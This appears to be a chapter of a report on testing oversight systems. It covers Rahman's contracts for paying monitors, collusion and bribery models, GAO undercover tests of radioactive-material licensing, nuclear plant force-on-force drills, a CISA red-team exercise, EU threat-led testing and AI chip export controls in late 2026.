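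In another of the 2007 experiments that Chen and Howe describe, people found a rare tool more often if a different tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44 per cent of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 per cent. If these results carry over to the warehouse gates, guards will become good at finding untagged crates if the regulator keeps sending them, but may be no better at spotting a copied tag. They could become worse at that if they have less time to look for it.

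Software can adapt in the same way if its engineers correct it after every missed probe. After a year it may catch every kind of breach the regulator has sent and still miss a kind she hasn't tried. The corrections are useful, but the rising catch rate overstates the improvement. She can check for this by keeping some kinds of probe secret from the engineers. If the software catches 95 per cent of the kinds they have studied and 60 per cent of those they haven't, most of the progress is limited to the kinds they have studied.

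### Paying the monitor to look

A guard paid a flat wage might prefer reading a newspaper to watching, and nobody will notice as long as he reports that all is well. A bonus for reporting breaches would give him a reason to invent some. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract that solves both problems.

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010), the working version of the article, explains the idea with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, employs Bob to count the till every night and tell her whether the money matches the bills. She is too busy to check. If she pays him extra for reporting a shortfall, or for reporting none, he will give that report without counting. So on some nights she secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortfall, and on other nights only if he reports that the money matches, so he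 can't be sure of his wage unless he counts.

In the general case, an employer (the principal) hires a worker and a monitor. She usually tells the worker to work but occasionally secretly tells him to shirk. The monitor decides whether to watch and then reports "worked" or "shirked". The principal pays according to the report and her instruction. Rahman assumes that the principal can commit to the contract, that the monitor does not know the instruction, and that both employees care about their average pay and effort but not about how much the pay varies.

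Suppose watching costs the monitor 10 per period in effort, the principal plants shirking in 2 per cent of periods, and a watchful monitor catches 80 per cent of it. He then catches planted shirking in 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6 per cent of periods. If the principal pays a reward *R* for each catch, watching is worthwhile only if

0.016 × *R* ≥ 10, so *R* ≥ 625.

The reward is large because the monitor seldom earns it. On average he collects it once in about 62 periods, which is just enough to compensate him for his effort. If a period is a working day, a diligent monitor has about a 2 per cent chance of earning nothing in a 250-day year. A real employee would probably want extra pay for that risk.

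The reward alone doesn't work, because the monitor can report "shirked" every time without looking. He then earns the reward in every planted period, an average of 0.02 × 625 = 12.5 per period, with no effort. The principal must therefore penalise him for reporting shirking when she had told the worker to work. She gives that instruction in 98 per cent of periods, so the penalty has to be at least 12.5 ÷ 0.98, or about 12.76.

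| What the monitor does | Average gain with the reward only | With the reward and a penalty of 12.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Watches and reports what he sees | 0 | 0 |
| Never watches, always reports "worked" | 0 | 0 |
| Never watches, always reports "shirked" | 12.5 | 0 |

At these minimum amounts, he has no reason to prefer any of the three options. With a reward of 650 and a penalty of 15, watching earns him 0.40 per period, while accusing blindly loses him 1.70.

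The figures assume that a watchful monitor never accuses a worker by mistake. If he does so in 1 per cent of the periods when the worker works, the minimum reward rises to about 633 and the minimum penalty to about 12.92. A penalty far above this minimum may deter an honest monitor from reporting anything doubtful.

Rahman's own example has no fine, and a monitor who watches always sees correctly whether the worker shirked. With the same cost and share of planted shirking, the principal would pay 500 for a correct report of "shirked" and about 10.20 for a correct report of "worked". A monitor who wrongly accuses the worker forgoes the 10.20, which has the same effect as a fine.

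In the model the worker always obeys, so the only shirking the monitor sees is planted. Real guards also see real breaches, and a contract that pays a guard only when his report matches the worker's instruction would fine him for reporting one. With a reward of 625 and a penalty of 12.76, he would still do better to report what he sees unless real breaches were more than about 49 times as common as planted ones. A sensible principal would waive the fine whenever he had evidence of a real breach.

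### When the contract works

If the worker never shirks, the monitor knows the right answer without looking, so the principal can't get both a worker who always works and a monitor who checks him. But she can come as close to that as she likes by planting less shirking and paying more for each catch. Planting shirking in 0.1 per cent of periods raises the minimum reward to 12,500. Rahman calls a pattern of behaviour "virtually enforceable" if a principal can approach it in this way.

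He proves that a pattern is virtually enforceable, whatever the employees' preferences, if and only if every departure from it is detectable. A departure is detectable if it changes the probability of some report or other signal for at least one combination of instructions. The principal can use different combinations to detect different departures, such as planted shirking to expose a monitor who always reports "worked" and ordinary work to expose one who always reports "shirked".

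Rahman's theorem allows some of the monitor's shortcuts to be undetectable. If an easier way of watching produces the same reports as careful watching would, whatever the worker does, the worker is under the same scrutiny. The principal loses nothing, so she doesn't need another monitor to prevent the shortcut.

If the reward is limited, the principal has to plant shirking more often. With a maximum reward of 200, she must plant it in at least 6.25 per cent of periods, and each time she loses the output the worker would have produced. Rahman suggests that a harmless signal could sometimes replace the shirking, such as asking the worker to change the colour of his socks. That would show whether the monitor was looking at the worker, but not whether the monitor would recognise shirking.

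The low-prevalence effect makes rare planting more expensive than the model implies. Halving the planted share from 2 to 1 per cent would double the reward to 1,250 if the monitor still caught 80 per cent. If rarity reduced his catch rate to 60 per cent, the reward would have to be about 1,670. More money might keep him looking longer, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that when rewards and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect on people's searches.

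Similar arrangements already exist, although few pay for each catch as Rahman's contract does. He cites the covert tests at American airports, and also police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand them in. When Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, pays people to judge pictures, it mixes in some whose quality is already known.

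### Collusion

The contract depends on the monitor not knowing the instruction, but the worker knows it and could tell the monitor. The monitor could then stop watching, report "shirked" only when the worker tips him off, and collect every reward. In the example he would gain 12.5 per period, so each tip is worth up to 625 to him. The worker could also shirk in all the other periods without being reported.

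Rahman acknowledges this weakness. He first replies that a tip is only talk, and the monitor may ignore it if he expects the worker to lie. He also modifies the payments so that the worker gains nothing by telling the truth about his instruction, but he concedes that this can't stop the monitor from buying the information. He says a principal with a second worker can write a contract that resists collusion, though he treats collusion in general as a further problem to add to the basic model.

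Another option is to add a second monitor who watches the first. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, shows why even a long chain of monitors may not help. A monitor who catches the person before him can take a bribe to stay silent, so his reward for reporting must exceed the punishment that person would pay to avoid. But a large reward tempts him to accuse people without investigating. Only punishment by the next monitor can deter this, and that monitor needs a still larger reward. If investigations sometimes fail to find the truth, the required rewards grow without limit along the chain. If rewards are capped, nobody investigates honestly unless some people have ethical motives, and the model assumes that nobody does.

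Keeping the monitor's pay secret can make bribery more expensive. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models an offender who bribes a monitor to destroy evidence. The monitor loses his pay if the principal discovers it. Suppose an offence is worth 6 to the offender, a report would cost him 10, and the principal discovers half of all false reports. A monitor who earns a bonus of *w* risks losing *w*/2 on average, so he accepts any bribe above that. The principal has to pay a bonus of 12 to make the offence unprofitable.

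Now suppose she gives 40 per cent of monitors no bonus and 60 per cent a bonus of 12, and the offender doesn't know which kind he faces. A tiny bribe works 40 per cent of the time and leaves him with an expected penalty of 6, which cancels his gain. A bribe of 6 always works, but it cancels his gain too. This scheme lowers the average bonus from 12 to 7.2. Ortner and Chassang find that the best random scheme can save more than half the cost under plausible assumptions. But they warn that it can backfire if monitors already differ in how reluctant they are to take bribes and the offender can't see those differences. The scheme also fails if a monitor can prove his pay to the offender.

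An overseer might vary the reward for catching a probe in the same way, so that a worker selling a tip would not know what to charge. She could also replace the guards more often. In a model by Marinovic and Szydlowski (2019), long-serving monitors begin to take bribes to hide what they find, and term limits reduce cheating.

### A principal who does not pay

After a catch, the principal in the example owes the monitor 625. If only she and the worker know about the instruction, she can save the money by denying that she gave it. Strulovici makes a related objection, that Rahman's scheme is vulnerable to corruption between the principal and the worker. The principal could, for instance, pay the worker a small sum to support her denial. A monitor who expects this will not bother to watch, however large the promised reward.

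Rahman's basic model avoids the problem by assuming that the principal is bound by the contract and that everyone can verify her instruction afterwards. For cases where they can't verify it, he considers letting the worker decide at random whether to shirk and report his choice, with the monitor rewarded only if their reports agree. This doesn't rely on the principal's word about what she told the worker, but the worker has to be exactly indifferent between working and shirking, so a small error about his preferences could make the arrangement fail.

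With two workers, Rahman can remove the principal's temptation to lie about her instructions altogether. The principal usually tells both to work and occasionally tells one of them, chosen at random, to shirk. When the monitor's report is right, the monitor pays those who worked. When it is wrong about one worker, he pays a penalty to the other, and when it is wrong about both, he pays a very large penalty to each. The payments always add up to zero among the three employees, so the principal never pays or receives anything and has no reason to lie. But someone has to make sure the monitor can afford the penalties.

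Other economists have studied the effects of a principal's unreliability. Khalil, Lawarrée and Scott (2015), in *Private monitoring, collusion, and the timing of information*, note that a principal with private information may misstate it to reduce an employee's pay, and that restoring her credibility can mean deliberately wasting money, because lying saves her nothing if she has to spend the same amount whatever she says. In a model by Bohren and Kravitz, a firm needs to monitor only extremely rarely if it can commit to revealing what other workers report, but more often if it can hide their reports.

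An overseer who wants her guards to believe they will be rewarded for catching probes can give an outside auditor a sealed list of the probes and the reward money before the period begins. At the end, the auditor opens the list and pays the guards for each probe they caught. He must be hard for both the guards and the overseer to bribe, and he is one more person who could leak the list.

### A monitor who recognises the planted cases

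In Rahman's model, a worker who shirks on instruction does exactly what he would do if he shirked by choice, so the monitor sees the same thing in both cases. But a staged breach may have a feature that gives it away, as when airport officers noticed testers who always used the same bag. A monitor can then look for that feature and ignore everything else.

Suppose checking for the sign costs the monitor 1 per period and reveals 80 per cent of the planted cases but none of the real ones. He collects as many rewards as a watchful monitor, and his effort costs him 9 less. Raising the reward to 1,000 or 10,000 doesn't help, because it raises his income equally whether he watches or only checks for the sign. The principal sees 80 per cent of her probes caught and no false accusations, while real shirking goes undetected.

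If the sign reveals a share *r* of planted cases and proper watching reveals 80 per cent, he prefers to watch properly only if

0.02 × *R* × (0.8 − *r*) ≥ 9.

If a sign reveals half the planted cases, the minimum reward is 1,500, and if it reveals 70 per cent, the minimum is 4,500. If it reveals 80 per cent or more, no reward is enough.

Unlike the harmless shortcuts that Rahman's theorem allows, this one produces the same reports only when the principal planted the shirking. To check for it, she can ask someone who has never staged probes to design a few by a different method. If the monitor catches 80 per cent of the familiar probes and almost none of the new ones, he has probably learned to recognise the old design. But he may also find the new kind harder, so she should try the new probes on a monitor who has seen neither kind. Until she has a design that he can't recognise, paying him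 more for each catch will only encourage him to look for the sign that a violation was planted.

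## Mock intrusions and undercover purchases that test the whole chain of enforcement

On 14 December 2005, two pairs of GAO investigators drove into the United States with radioactive material in their car boots, one pair from Canada and the other from Mexico. The material set off the radiation monitors at both crossings. Border inspectors pulled the cars over, scanned them with hand-held instruments and asked for papers. The investigators produced a forged licence and a forged shipping document, and the inspectors let them in. Kutz (2006) told a Senate subcommittee in *Border Security* that the inspectors had followed most of their agency's policy.

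The monitors would have passed an engineer's test that day, and a supervisor watching the inspectors would have found little wrong. But only the licence distinguished a legal shipment from smuggling, and no inspector questioned it. A week later the border agency agreed to work out a way to verify such licences with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal body responsible for them.

### How every part can pass while the whole fails

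An end-to-end test stages a breach and lets it run until somebody stops it or it succeeds. Such a test at the border revealed that nobody was required to check whether a driver's licence to carry radioactive material was genuine. The monitors detected the material in the cars, and the inspectors confirmed only that the drivers had a licence.

Drug tests for American lorry drivers had a similar gap. Kutz (2007), in *Investigative Operations*, reports that GAO investigators with bogus driving licences got into all 24 of the urine collection sites they tried. A driver who used drugs could therefore have sent a friend and been cleared, even if the laboratory analysed the friend's sample perfectly and passed every blind test of its chemistry. At eight of the sites the investigators handed in adulterated or synthetic samples, and neither the collectors nor the laboratories noticed. Applying the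 method for a clean record to these eight misses in eight tries gives an upper limit of 31 per cent on the chance that collection and laboratory testing together catch such a sample.

A good check also fails if people can get around it. After the hurricanes of 2005, GAO investigators applied for disaster aid under invented identities. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's website checked their data and rejected them. They registered by telephone instead, and the agency sent them cheques.

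Enforcement can fail simply because it is slow. Suppose a lorry with an illegal crate is beyond the northern regulator's reach 30 minutes after it leaves the warehouse. On average, a guard takes 8 minutes to judge the alarm, a dispatcher takes 5 to find a patrol, and the patrol takes 12 to catch up. The total is 25 minutes, which looks safe, but the times vary, with standard deviations of 3, 2 and 4 minutes. If the delays are independent and follow bell curves, the standard deviation of the total is

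√(3² + 2² + 4²) ≈ 5.4 minutes,

and the patrol arrives in time in 82 per cent of cases. If busy nights slow all three steps together, the standard deviation can be as high as 9 minutes, and the figure falls to 71 per cent. An overseer who timed each step on a different day would miss this. She would find it by sending crates through the gate on various nights and timing how long the patrol takes to stop the lorry.

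End-to-end tests are slow and expensive, so overseers usually run only a few. GAO's border test consisted of two crossings, and inspectors missed the forged papers both times. That result is compatible with a detection probability as high as 78 per cent, so it gives little indication of how often inspectors let forged papers through. It is much better evidence that they had no routine way to recognise forgeries.

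### Three attempts to buy radioactive material

Hospitals, builders and laboratories use radioactive material, and anyone who wants a dangerous quantity needs a licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues some licences, and "agreement states", which have taken over licensing under an agreement with the NRC, issue the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. A category 3 quantity can permanently injure someone who handles it for some hours, and category 2 begins at ten times the minimum for category 3. The worry is a dirty bomb, which would scatter the material with ordinary explosives.

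GAO has published three investigations of whether a buyer with no legitimate use could get a licence or the material.

| Report | What the investigators tried to do | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Get a licence for a company that existed only on paper | 2 | 1 |
| 2007 | Get a supplier to accept an order that exceeded the licence | 2 | 2 |
| 2016 | Get a licence for a company with an empty rented building | 3 | 1 |
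| 2016 | Get a supplier to accept an order, once with the real licence and once with an altered copy | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | Buy from an American seller with a forged licence | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | Buy from a foreign seller with a forged licence | 1 | 0 |

The last row counts only the one foreign purchase that the investigators were ready to complete.

The first investigation tested the NRC's response to a 2003 GAO recommendation that it verify what buyers intended to do with the material before they could purchase any. The NRC's guidance, issued in December 2006, listed 12 checks, such as searching for the company on the internet, but an examiner who saw no reason for suspicion could skip them. GAO's investigators applied for a licence two months later, as Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) report in *Nuclear Security*. An NRC examiner telephoned to explain what was wrong with the application and asked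 the company to certify, for example, that it would return its machines to its office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators certified this anyway, and the licence arrived four weeks after they had applied. In the agreement state, the examiner said that she would visit before granting a licence, and the investigators withdrew their application.

An entry dated 9 July 2007 in GAO's list of recommendations marks the 2003 recommendation as "implemented" and cites the new guidance. Three days later, Kutz and colleagues told the Senate how easily they had got past that guidance. A year later, GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2008) described the NRC's progress on the same recommendation as limited. Whoever made the entry had evidently checked that the guidance existed, which is much easier than checking that it works.

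The NRC suspended the licensing programme as soon as GAO had briefed it on the 2007 result, and within two weeks it issued further guidance on when examiners should meet an applicant or visit the premises. It later told its offices and the agreement states to visit every applicant they did not know.

For the second investigation, in 2015, GAO therefore rented a building for each of three invented companies but left the buildings empty. An NRC regional office and one agreement state each visited a site and refused a licence. The security association ASIS International quotes the investigators as saying they had trouble answering detailed questions about a business that did not exist. In the third case, a state official saw the empty site, accepted the investigators' assurances and handed them the licence at the end of the visit. According to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*,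 the state later concluded that the official had not followed all of its procedures.

Examiners stopped one of two applications in the first investigation and two of three in the second. These counts are too small to show an improvement, since two catches in three are compatible with any detection probability from 9 to 99 per cent. But the NRC's own staff, who had approved a company in 2007 without visiting it, refused one in 2015 after a visit. The repair had worked at the NRC, but elsewhere it still depended on how sceptical one official was.

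The state revoked the licence and warned suppliers. The NRC told all agreement states to stop presuming that applicants act in good faith, ran three training sessions in November and December 2015, and tightened the guidance on visits in 2019. GAO's updated page for *Nuclear Security* (2016) now lists the recommendation about visits as implemented.

### A repair that stalled

Better visits cannot catch a buyer who never applies for a licence. In the third investigation, GAO forged a licence. Sellers of category 1 and 2 quantities have to confirm a licence with the regulator or in a national database, but sellers of category 3 quantities may accept a copy from the buyer. Two American companies accepted GAO's forged copy. After the 2015 test, the NRC had stressed that GAO never obtained any material. This time GAO came about as close as it safely could. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022)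 explains that the investigators paid, inspected the packages on arrival and then refused delivery, so the material never left the control of the seller or the shipper.

Both sellers had followed the rules. Careful companies could lawfully have done the same, so the result does not depend on whether GAO happened to choose two careless ones.

The foreign seller did more than the rules required by asking the agreement state about the licence, although it stood to lose a sale. The state recognised the forgery and called the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which contacted GAO. This is the best result in the series, since the seller, the state and the police each did their part. It also supports GAO's 2016 recommendation to require every seller to make the same enquiry.

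The NRC agreed with the aim but wanted to reach it through a new rule, which it expected to finish at the end of 2023 at the earliest. Officials said they could immediately order sellers to telephone the regulator but did not see enough reason to. The NRC and GAO disagreed because they count different harms from a dirty bomb. The NRC considers prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which are unlikely even with quantities well above category 3. GAO also counts deaths during an evacuation and the cost of cleaning up. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that cost $156 million, although the quantity involved was below category 3.

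In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners split two to two on the draft rule and so did not adopt it. That year GAO suggested that Congress consider imposing stronger checks itself. According to GAO's page on the 2022 report, the NRC had taken no further action on the rule as of March 2026. It had also postponed work on licences that are harder to forge, and expected to finish testing them in early 2027.

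All three investigations found the same weakness at the point of sale, and the regulator has known about it for 19 years. More undercover purchases would probably not change that. The two agencies disagree about how much harm a missed breach would do, and covert tests can't settle that question.

GAO found in 2008, and again in 2018, that the border agency had not properly implemented the changes it adopted after the 2005 crossings. The agency then updated its procedures, and GAO hoped to test the update by importing a small quantity. Some foreign sellers referred the investigators to American subsidiaries, whose goods would never cross the border. Others sold only larger quantities or did not use the shipper that GAO had vetted. GAO gave up the test because it could not run it safely, so the 2022 report does not show whether the update works.

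### Military goods for export

GAO's closest precedent for a test of export controls had two parts, a purchase and a shipment. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz 2009) describes how investigators used a bogus company to approach American sellers of military goods and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The 12 cases included a night-vision device, a sensor suitable for guided bombs and a switch that can detonate a nuclear weapon. The investigators obtained the goods in 11 cases. In the twelfth, they decided the instrument was too expensive, but the seller confirmed that the sale would have gone through.

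Exporting such goods often requires a government licence, but selling them inside the country does not. The sellers had no legal duty to investigate a domestic buyer, though they could be liable if they knew he meant to export the goods illegally. Several made voluntary checks. One seller of body armour became suspicious because the delivery address differed from the billing address, so it telephoned the credit card company and accepted a valid card as proof that the customer was genuine. The card's validity could not show whether he planned to export the armour.

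For the second half, the manufacturers supplied dummy versions, and GAO mailed some of them to a country that smugglers often ship goods through. Police there had agreed to receive the parcels and check the seals. No American official had opened any. Kutz does not give the number of parcels, so nobody can calculate a miss rate.

Officials at the departments responsible for export control were not surprised. They said they had no practical way to search every parcel and traveller leaving the country. Kutz concluded that the government had to stop buyers at the point of sale, because it was unlikely to catch the goods afterwards. This seems right, because if customs officers open one outgoing parcel in 1,000, their chance of catching a smuggled item is at most 0.1 per cent, even if they are trained to recognise every forbidden item.

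GAO investigators also obtained surplus Defense Department equipment by deception more than once. By 2007 they had posed as contractors and collected goods worth about $1.1 million from two warehouses, where staff helped load the van. Almost ten years later, GAO invented a government agency and applied to a programme that gives surplus equipment to other agencies. Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017) reports that officials recommended changes to the applications, approved them, and let the investigators collect controlled items at three sites.

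The NRC examiner in 2007 had also helped the investigators correct their form. In both cases the officials made sure the paperwork was complete, but an invented organisation can complete its paperwork as well as a real one. A supervisor reviewing the files later would have found nothing missing.

### Permission to stage a breach

Investigators making an undercover purchase can be mistaken for criminals, so they need written authority and a way to stop the test. Kutz describes GAO's procedure in *Investigative Operations*. The investigators write a plan that states the purpose of the test, the legal issues and every step. An assistant director, the head of the investigations unit and two of GAO's top managers must approve it. When the test is away from headquarters, a second team watches from nearby. If someone uncovers the operation, this team identifies the investigators and alerts the police.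 If the investigators discover a serious and immediate threat to the public, they end the test and report the threat.

The tested agency learns about the operation only when GAO briefs it afterwards. GAO also uses only public information and equipment that anyone can buy. Because no insider helps plan the test, none can leak it, and the agency can't object that only someone with inside knowledge could have succeeded. The head of airport security made that objection about his own red team.

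Because the investigators must identify themselves, they don't see what the guards or police would have done after the second team steps forward, so they measure detection well but the response only in part. The foreign seller was an exception, because the state and the police had acted before GAO heard from them.

### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

At American nuclear power plants the response matters most, and the NRC tests it with mock battles called force-on-force exercises. A 2005 law requires one at each plant at least every three years. A trained team plays the attackers, both sides carry weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets, and referees decide who has been hit. The NRC bases the attackers' numbers and equipment on the "design basis threat", a largely secret description of the attack that a plant must be able to defeat.

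The attackers try to reach a "target set", a group of equipment whose combined loss could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. If they reach all of it and simulate its destruction, the plant's defence has failed. A guard force that spots the intruders at the fence but arrives too late fails, even though its sensors and alarm room worked.

In an earlier version of these exercises, during the 1990s, the attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants. Even that result may have made security look better than it was. GAO complained in 2003 that plants had received up to a year's notice and had sometimes fielded more guards than on an ordinary day. The NRC has since made the exercises more frequent and realistic. It reports to Congress every year and publishes the overall results, but keeps the weaknesses of individual plants secret.

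The guards still know when an exercise will take place, so it tests a guard force that is prepared. Advance notice is hard to avoid, because a guard with a loaded gun might shoot a mock attacker he mistook for a real one, and other guards have to protect the plant during the exercise.

The choice of attackers also caused a dispute. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired them from the security company Wackenhut, which also employed the guards at about half of the plants. Critics pointed out that the company would sometimes be attacking its own staff and would have little reason to embarrass them.

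### Five months inside a federal agency

A mock attack on a computer network can come without warning because the testers are in no danger of being shot. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested a large civilian federal agency, which it does not name. US law allows CISA to look for weaknesses in federal systems with or without an agency's permission. CISA's red team imitated a hostile state's hackers and gained control of the tested agency's main network.

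The exercise lasted about eight months, and the last three were a joint review with the defenders. SecurityWeek reports that CISA formally told the agency's security staff about the intrusion after five months and learned that they had not noticed it. Towards the end, the red team had imitated less skilled attackers to attract attention. One afternoon, a fault in the red team's software produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual.

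Five months is a minimum for the time to detection, because the period did not end with the defenders noticing the intruders. If they had the same chance of noticing them every week, and took τ months on average to do so, the chance of five months without detection would be e^(−5/τ). This falls below 5 per cent when τ is less than about 1.7 months, so the exercise rules out an average of seven weeks or less. It does not rule out three months, and it covers only one agency.

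The exercise also tested how the agency responded to a warning. The red team had got in partly through a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months, and it promptly reported the flaw to the few people in the agency who knew about the test. The agency then took more than two weeks to install the available patch, and it did not thoroughly investigate the affected machines, which would have revealed the intruders. Meanwhile, CISA found that an unknown outsider had exploited the same flaw.

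Each team at the agency held part of the evidence. CISA blames poor collection and analysis of logs, slow bureaucracy, decentralised teams, and software that looked mainly for signs of known attacks. The agency could work out how far the intruders had got only by combining the records from all its systems. The red team had left the logs intact so that the defenders could do this. During the joint review, it also helped them distinguish its traces from any left by a real intruder.

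### How European banks stage an attack on themselves

The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a voluntary framework for such exercises, in 2018. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made them compulsory for important banks and other financial firms that the authorities select. A&O Shearman's *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation on RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025) notes that DORA required the detailed standards to follow TIBER-EU. Those standards, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), appeared in the EU's Official Journal in June 2025.

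The tests are "threat-led", meaning the scenarios imitate attackers who might plausibly target the bank. A firm must normally undergo one at least every three years, on the live systems that serve its customers.

1. The responsible authority notifies the bank, which appoints a control team. Within six months the bank submits a document stating which critical functions and systems the test will cover. The bank's board approves it, and so must the authority.
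2. A specialist firm studies who might attack the bank and how. From its proposals the head of the control team selects at least three scenarios, again with the authority's approval.
3. The red team writes a plan and attacks for at least 12 weeks. The bank's defenders don't know about the test. The red team reports at least once a week to the control team and to the authority's test managers.
4. After the attack, the control team tells the defenders. The red team has four weeks to write its report. Within ten weeks the defenders write their own, and the two sides replay the attack together, step by step. They also work through what could have happened if either side had acted differently.
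5. Once the authority is satisfied with the reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the cause, the remedy, the person or department responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of leaving it alone. The authority then issues a certificate, so that supervisors in other EU countries need not repeat the test.

The control team makes it possible to keep the test secret. The regulation defines the team as staff of the tested firm and, where necessary, its suppliers. Everyone else learns about the test only if they need to, and the project has a code name. If an employee notices the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test, and the test managers have to agree. A GAO operation would end at that point, but a bank's test can continue, so the bank can learn whether the employee's warning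 reaches someone who acts on it.

The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens to damage data, interrupt an important service or harm another firm. If secrecy becomes impossible, the authority may allow attackers and defenders to finish the test together. The bank can then no longer measure how its defenders respond without warning, but it still learns where its weaknesses are.

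If the red team gets stuck, TIBER-EU allows the control team to give it a "leg-up", such as access that it failed to gain by itself. Without this help, an end-to-end test often doesn't reach the inner defences. If the outer defences stop eight attacks in ten, a bank that runs one test every three years might wait decades to learn whether the alarms inside work. A leg-up lets the red team test them at once. The bank has to record it, though, because an attack that succeeded with help does not show that a real attacker would have got that far.

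The control team works for the bank and may want it to do well. It selects the scenarios and knows when the attack will start, so it could warn a colleague or choose scenarios the defenders handle well. GAO avoids this conflict by telling nobody at the agency, but GAO does not have to keep a payment system running during the test. In the European approach, the authority approves the scope, the scenarios and the plan, and its test managers follow the attack from week to week. This makes favouritism harder, but a private warning to someone in the security department would not show up in the weekly reports.

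The repair plan is the biggest improvement on the American examples. A bank must name someone responsible and set a date, whereas the NRC's repair stalled on a tied vote after eight years of discussion. But a plan is only a promise, as was the guidance the NRC issued in 2006. The next compulsory test may be three years away and may use different scenarios, so a supervisor should ask the bank to repeat the successful attack sooner.

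## What can be tested on governed AI chips at the end of 2026

GAO could test the licence checks on radioactive material because those checks already existed. The equivalent checks on AI chips are mostly new, and some are only proposed. Nvidia offers software that its customers can use to report on their chips, and the US Commerce Department has limited the computing power that data centres may rent to Chinese companies. Congress has not yet passed a bill that would require location verification for exported chips.

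| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a verifier could check |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software | On general offer since May 2026, voluntary for most customers | Identity, software and condition of enrolled chips |
| Fleet Intelligence for cloud providers outside the US | Requirement announced on 30 November 2026, no start date | The same, and location, during government audits |
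| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Who rents how much computing power |
| Chip Security Act | Proposed | Whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country |

On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

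Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten smuggling schemes, and that the total depends heavily on whether 50 or 90 per cent of the smuggling is still hidden. If the exposed schemes moved 100,000 chips, for example, the total would be 200,000 with 50 per cent hidden and a million with 90 per cent hidden. Feinstein had the same problem with tax evasion.

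### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as an option for customers. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's technical description, the agent reads the chips' usage, power draw, temperature and reported errors. It sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer sees them on a dashboard. The agent can't change anything on the server, and its source code is public.

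Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence mainly for owners who want to find overheating or idle chips. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes how the customer enrols each machine and assigns it to a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country, but it describes no check that the machine is really there. The customer can mute a type of alert for the whole fleet and set how long the service keeps the data (365 days by default). The guide classes security alerts as non-critical, like low disk space, so the dashboard can show a machine as healthy while a security alert is active.

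These choices are reasonable for an owner with nothing to hide, but they suit a regulator much less well because the customer decides which chips are visible, where they seem to be, and which warnings anyone receives.

Nvidia may be able to do more than the guide describes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says the company has developed software that estimates a chip's position from network delays. Citing Bloomberg, it reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia already had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. It adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

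The requirement of 30 November goes further and applies to all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Customers are to use the software to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

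Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not say in the announcement when providers must comply, which chips the requirement covers, what happens to a provider that refuses, or whether BIS will receive data between audits. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not explain how it will verify location during an audit.

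Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, but no outsider has checked this figure. It is less than a quarter of the estimated number of chips smuggled to China in two years. As long as enrolment is mostly voluntary, the chips that matter most to an enforcer are the least likely to be enrolled.

### The limit on rented computing power

A Chinese company that can rent a chip in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle one. BIS released an interim rule on 16 November to address this. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of computing power in US export rules. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau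 or in one of 22 countries that include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's start, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

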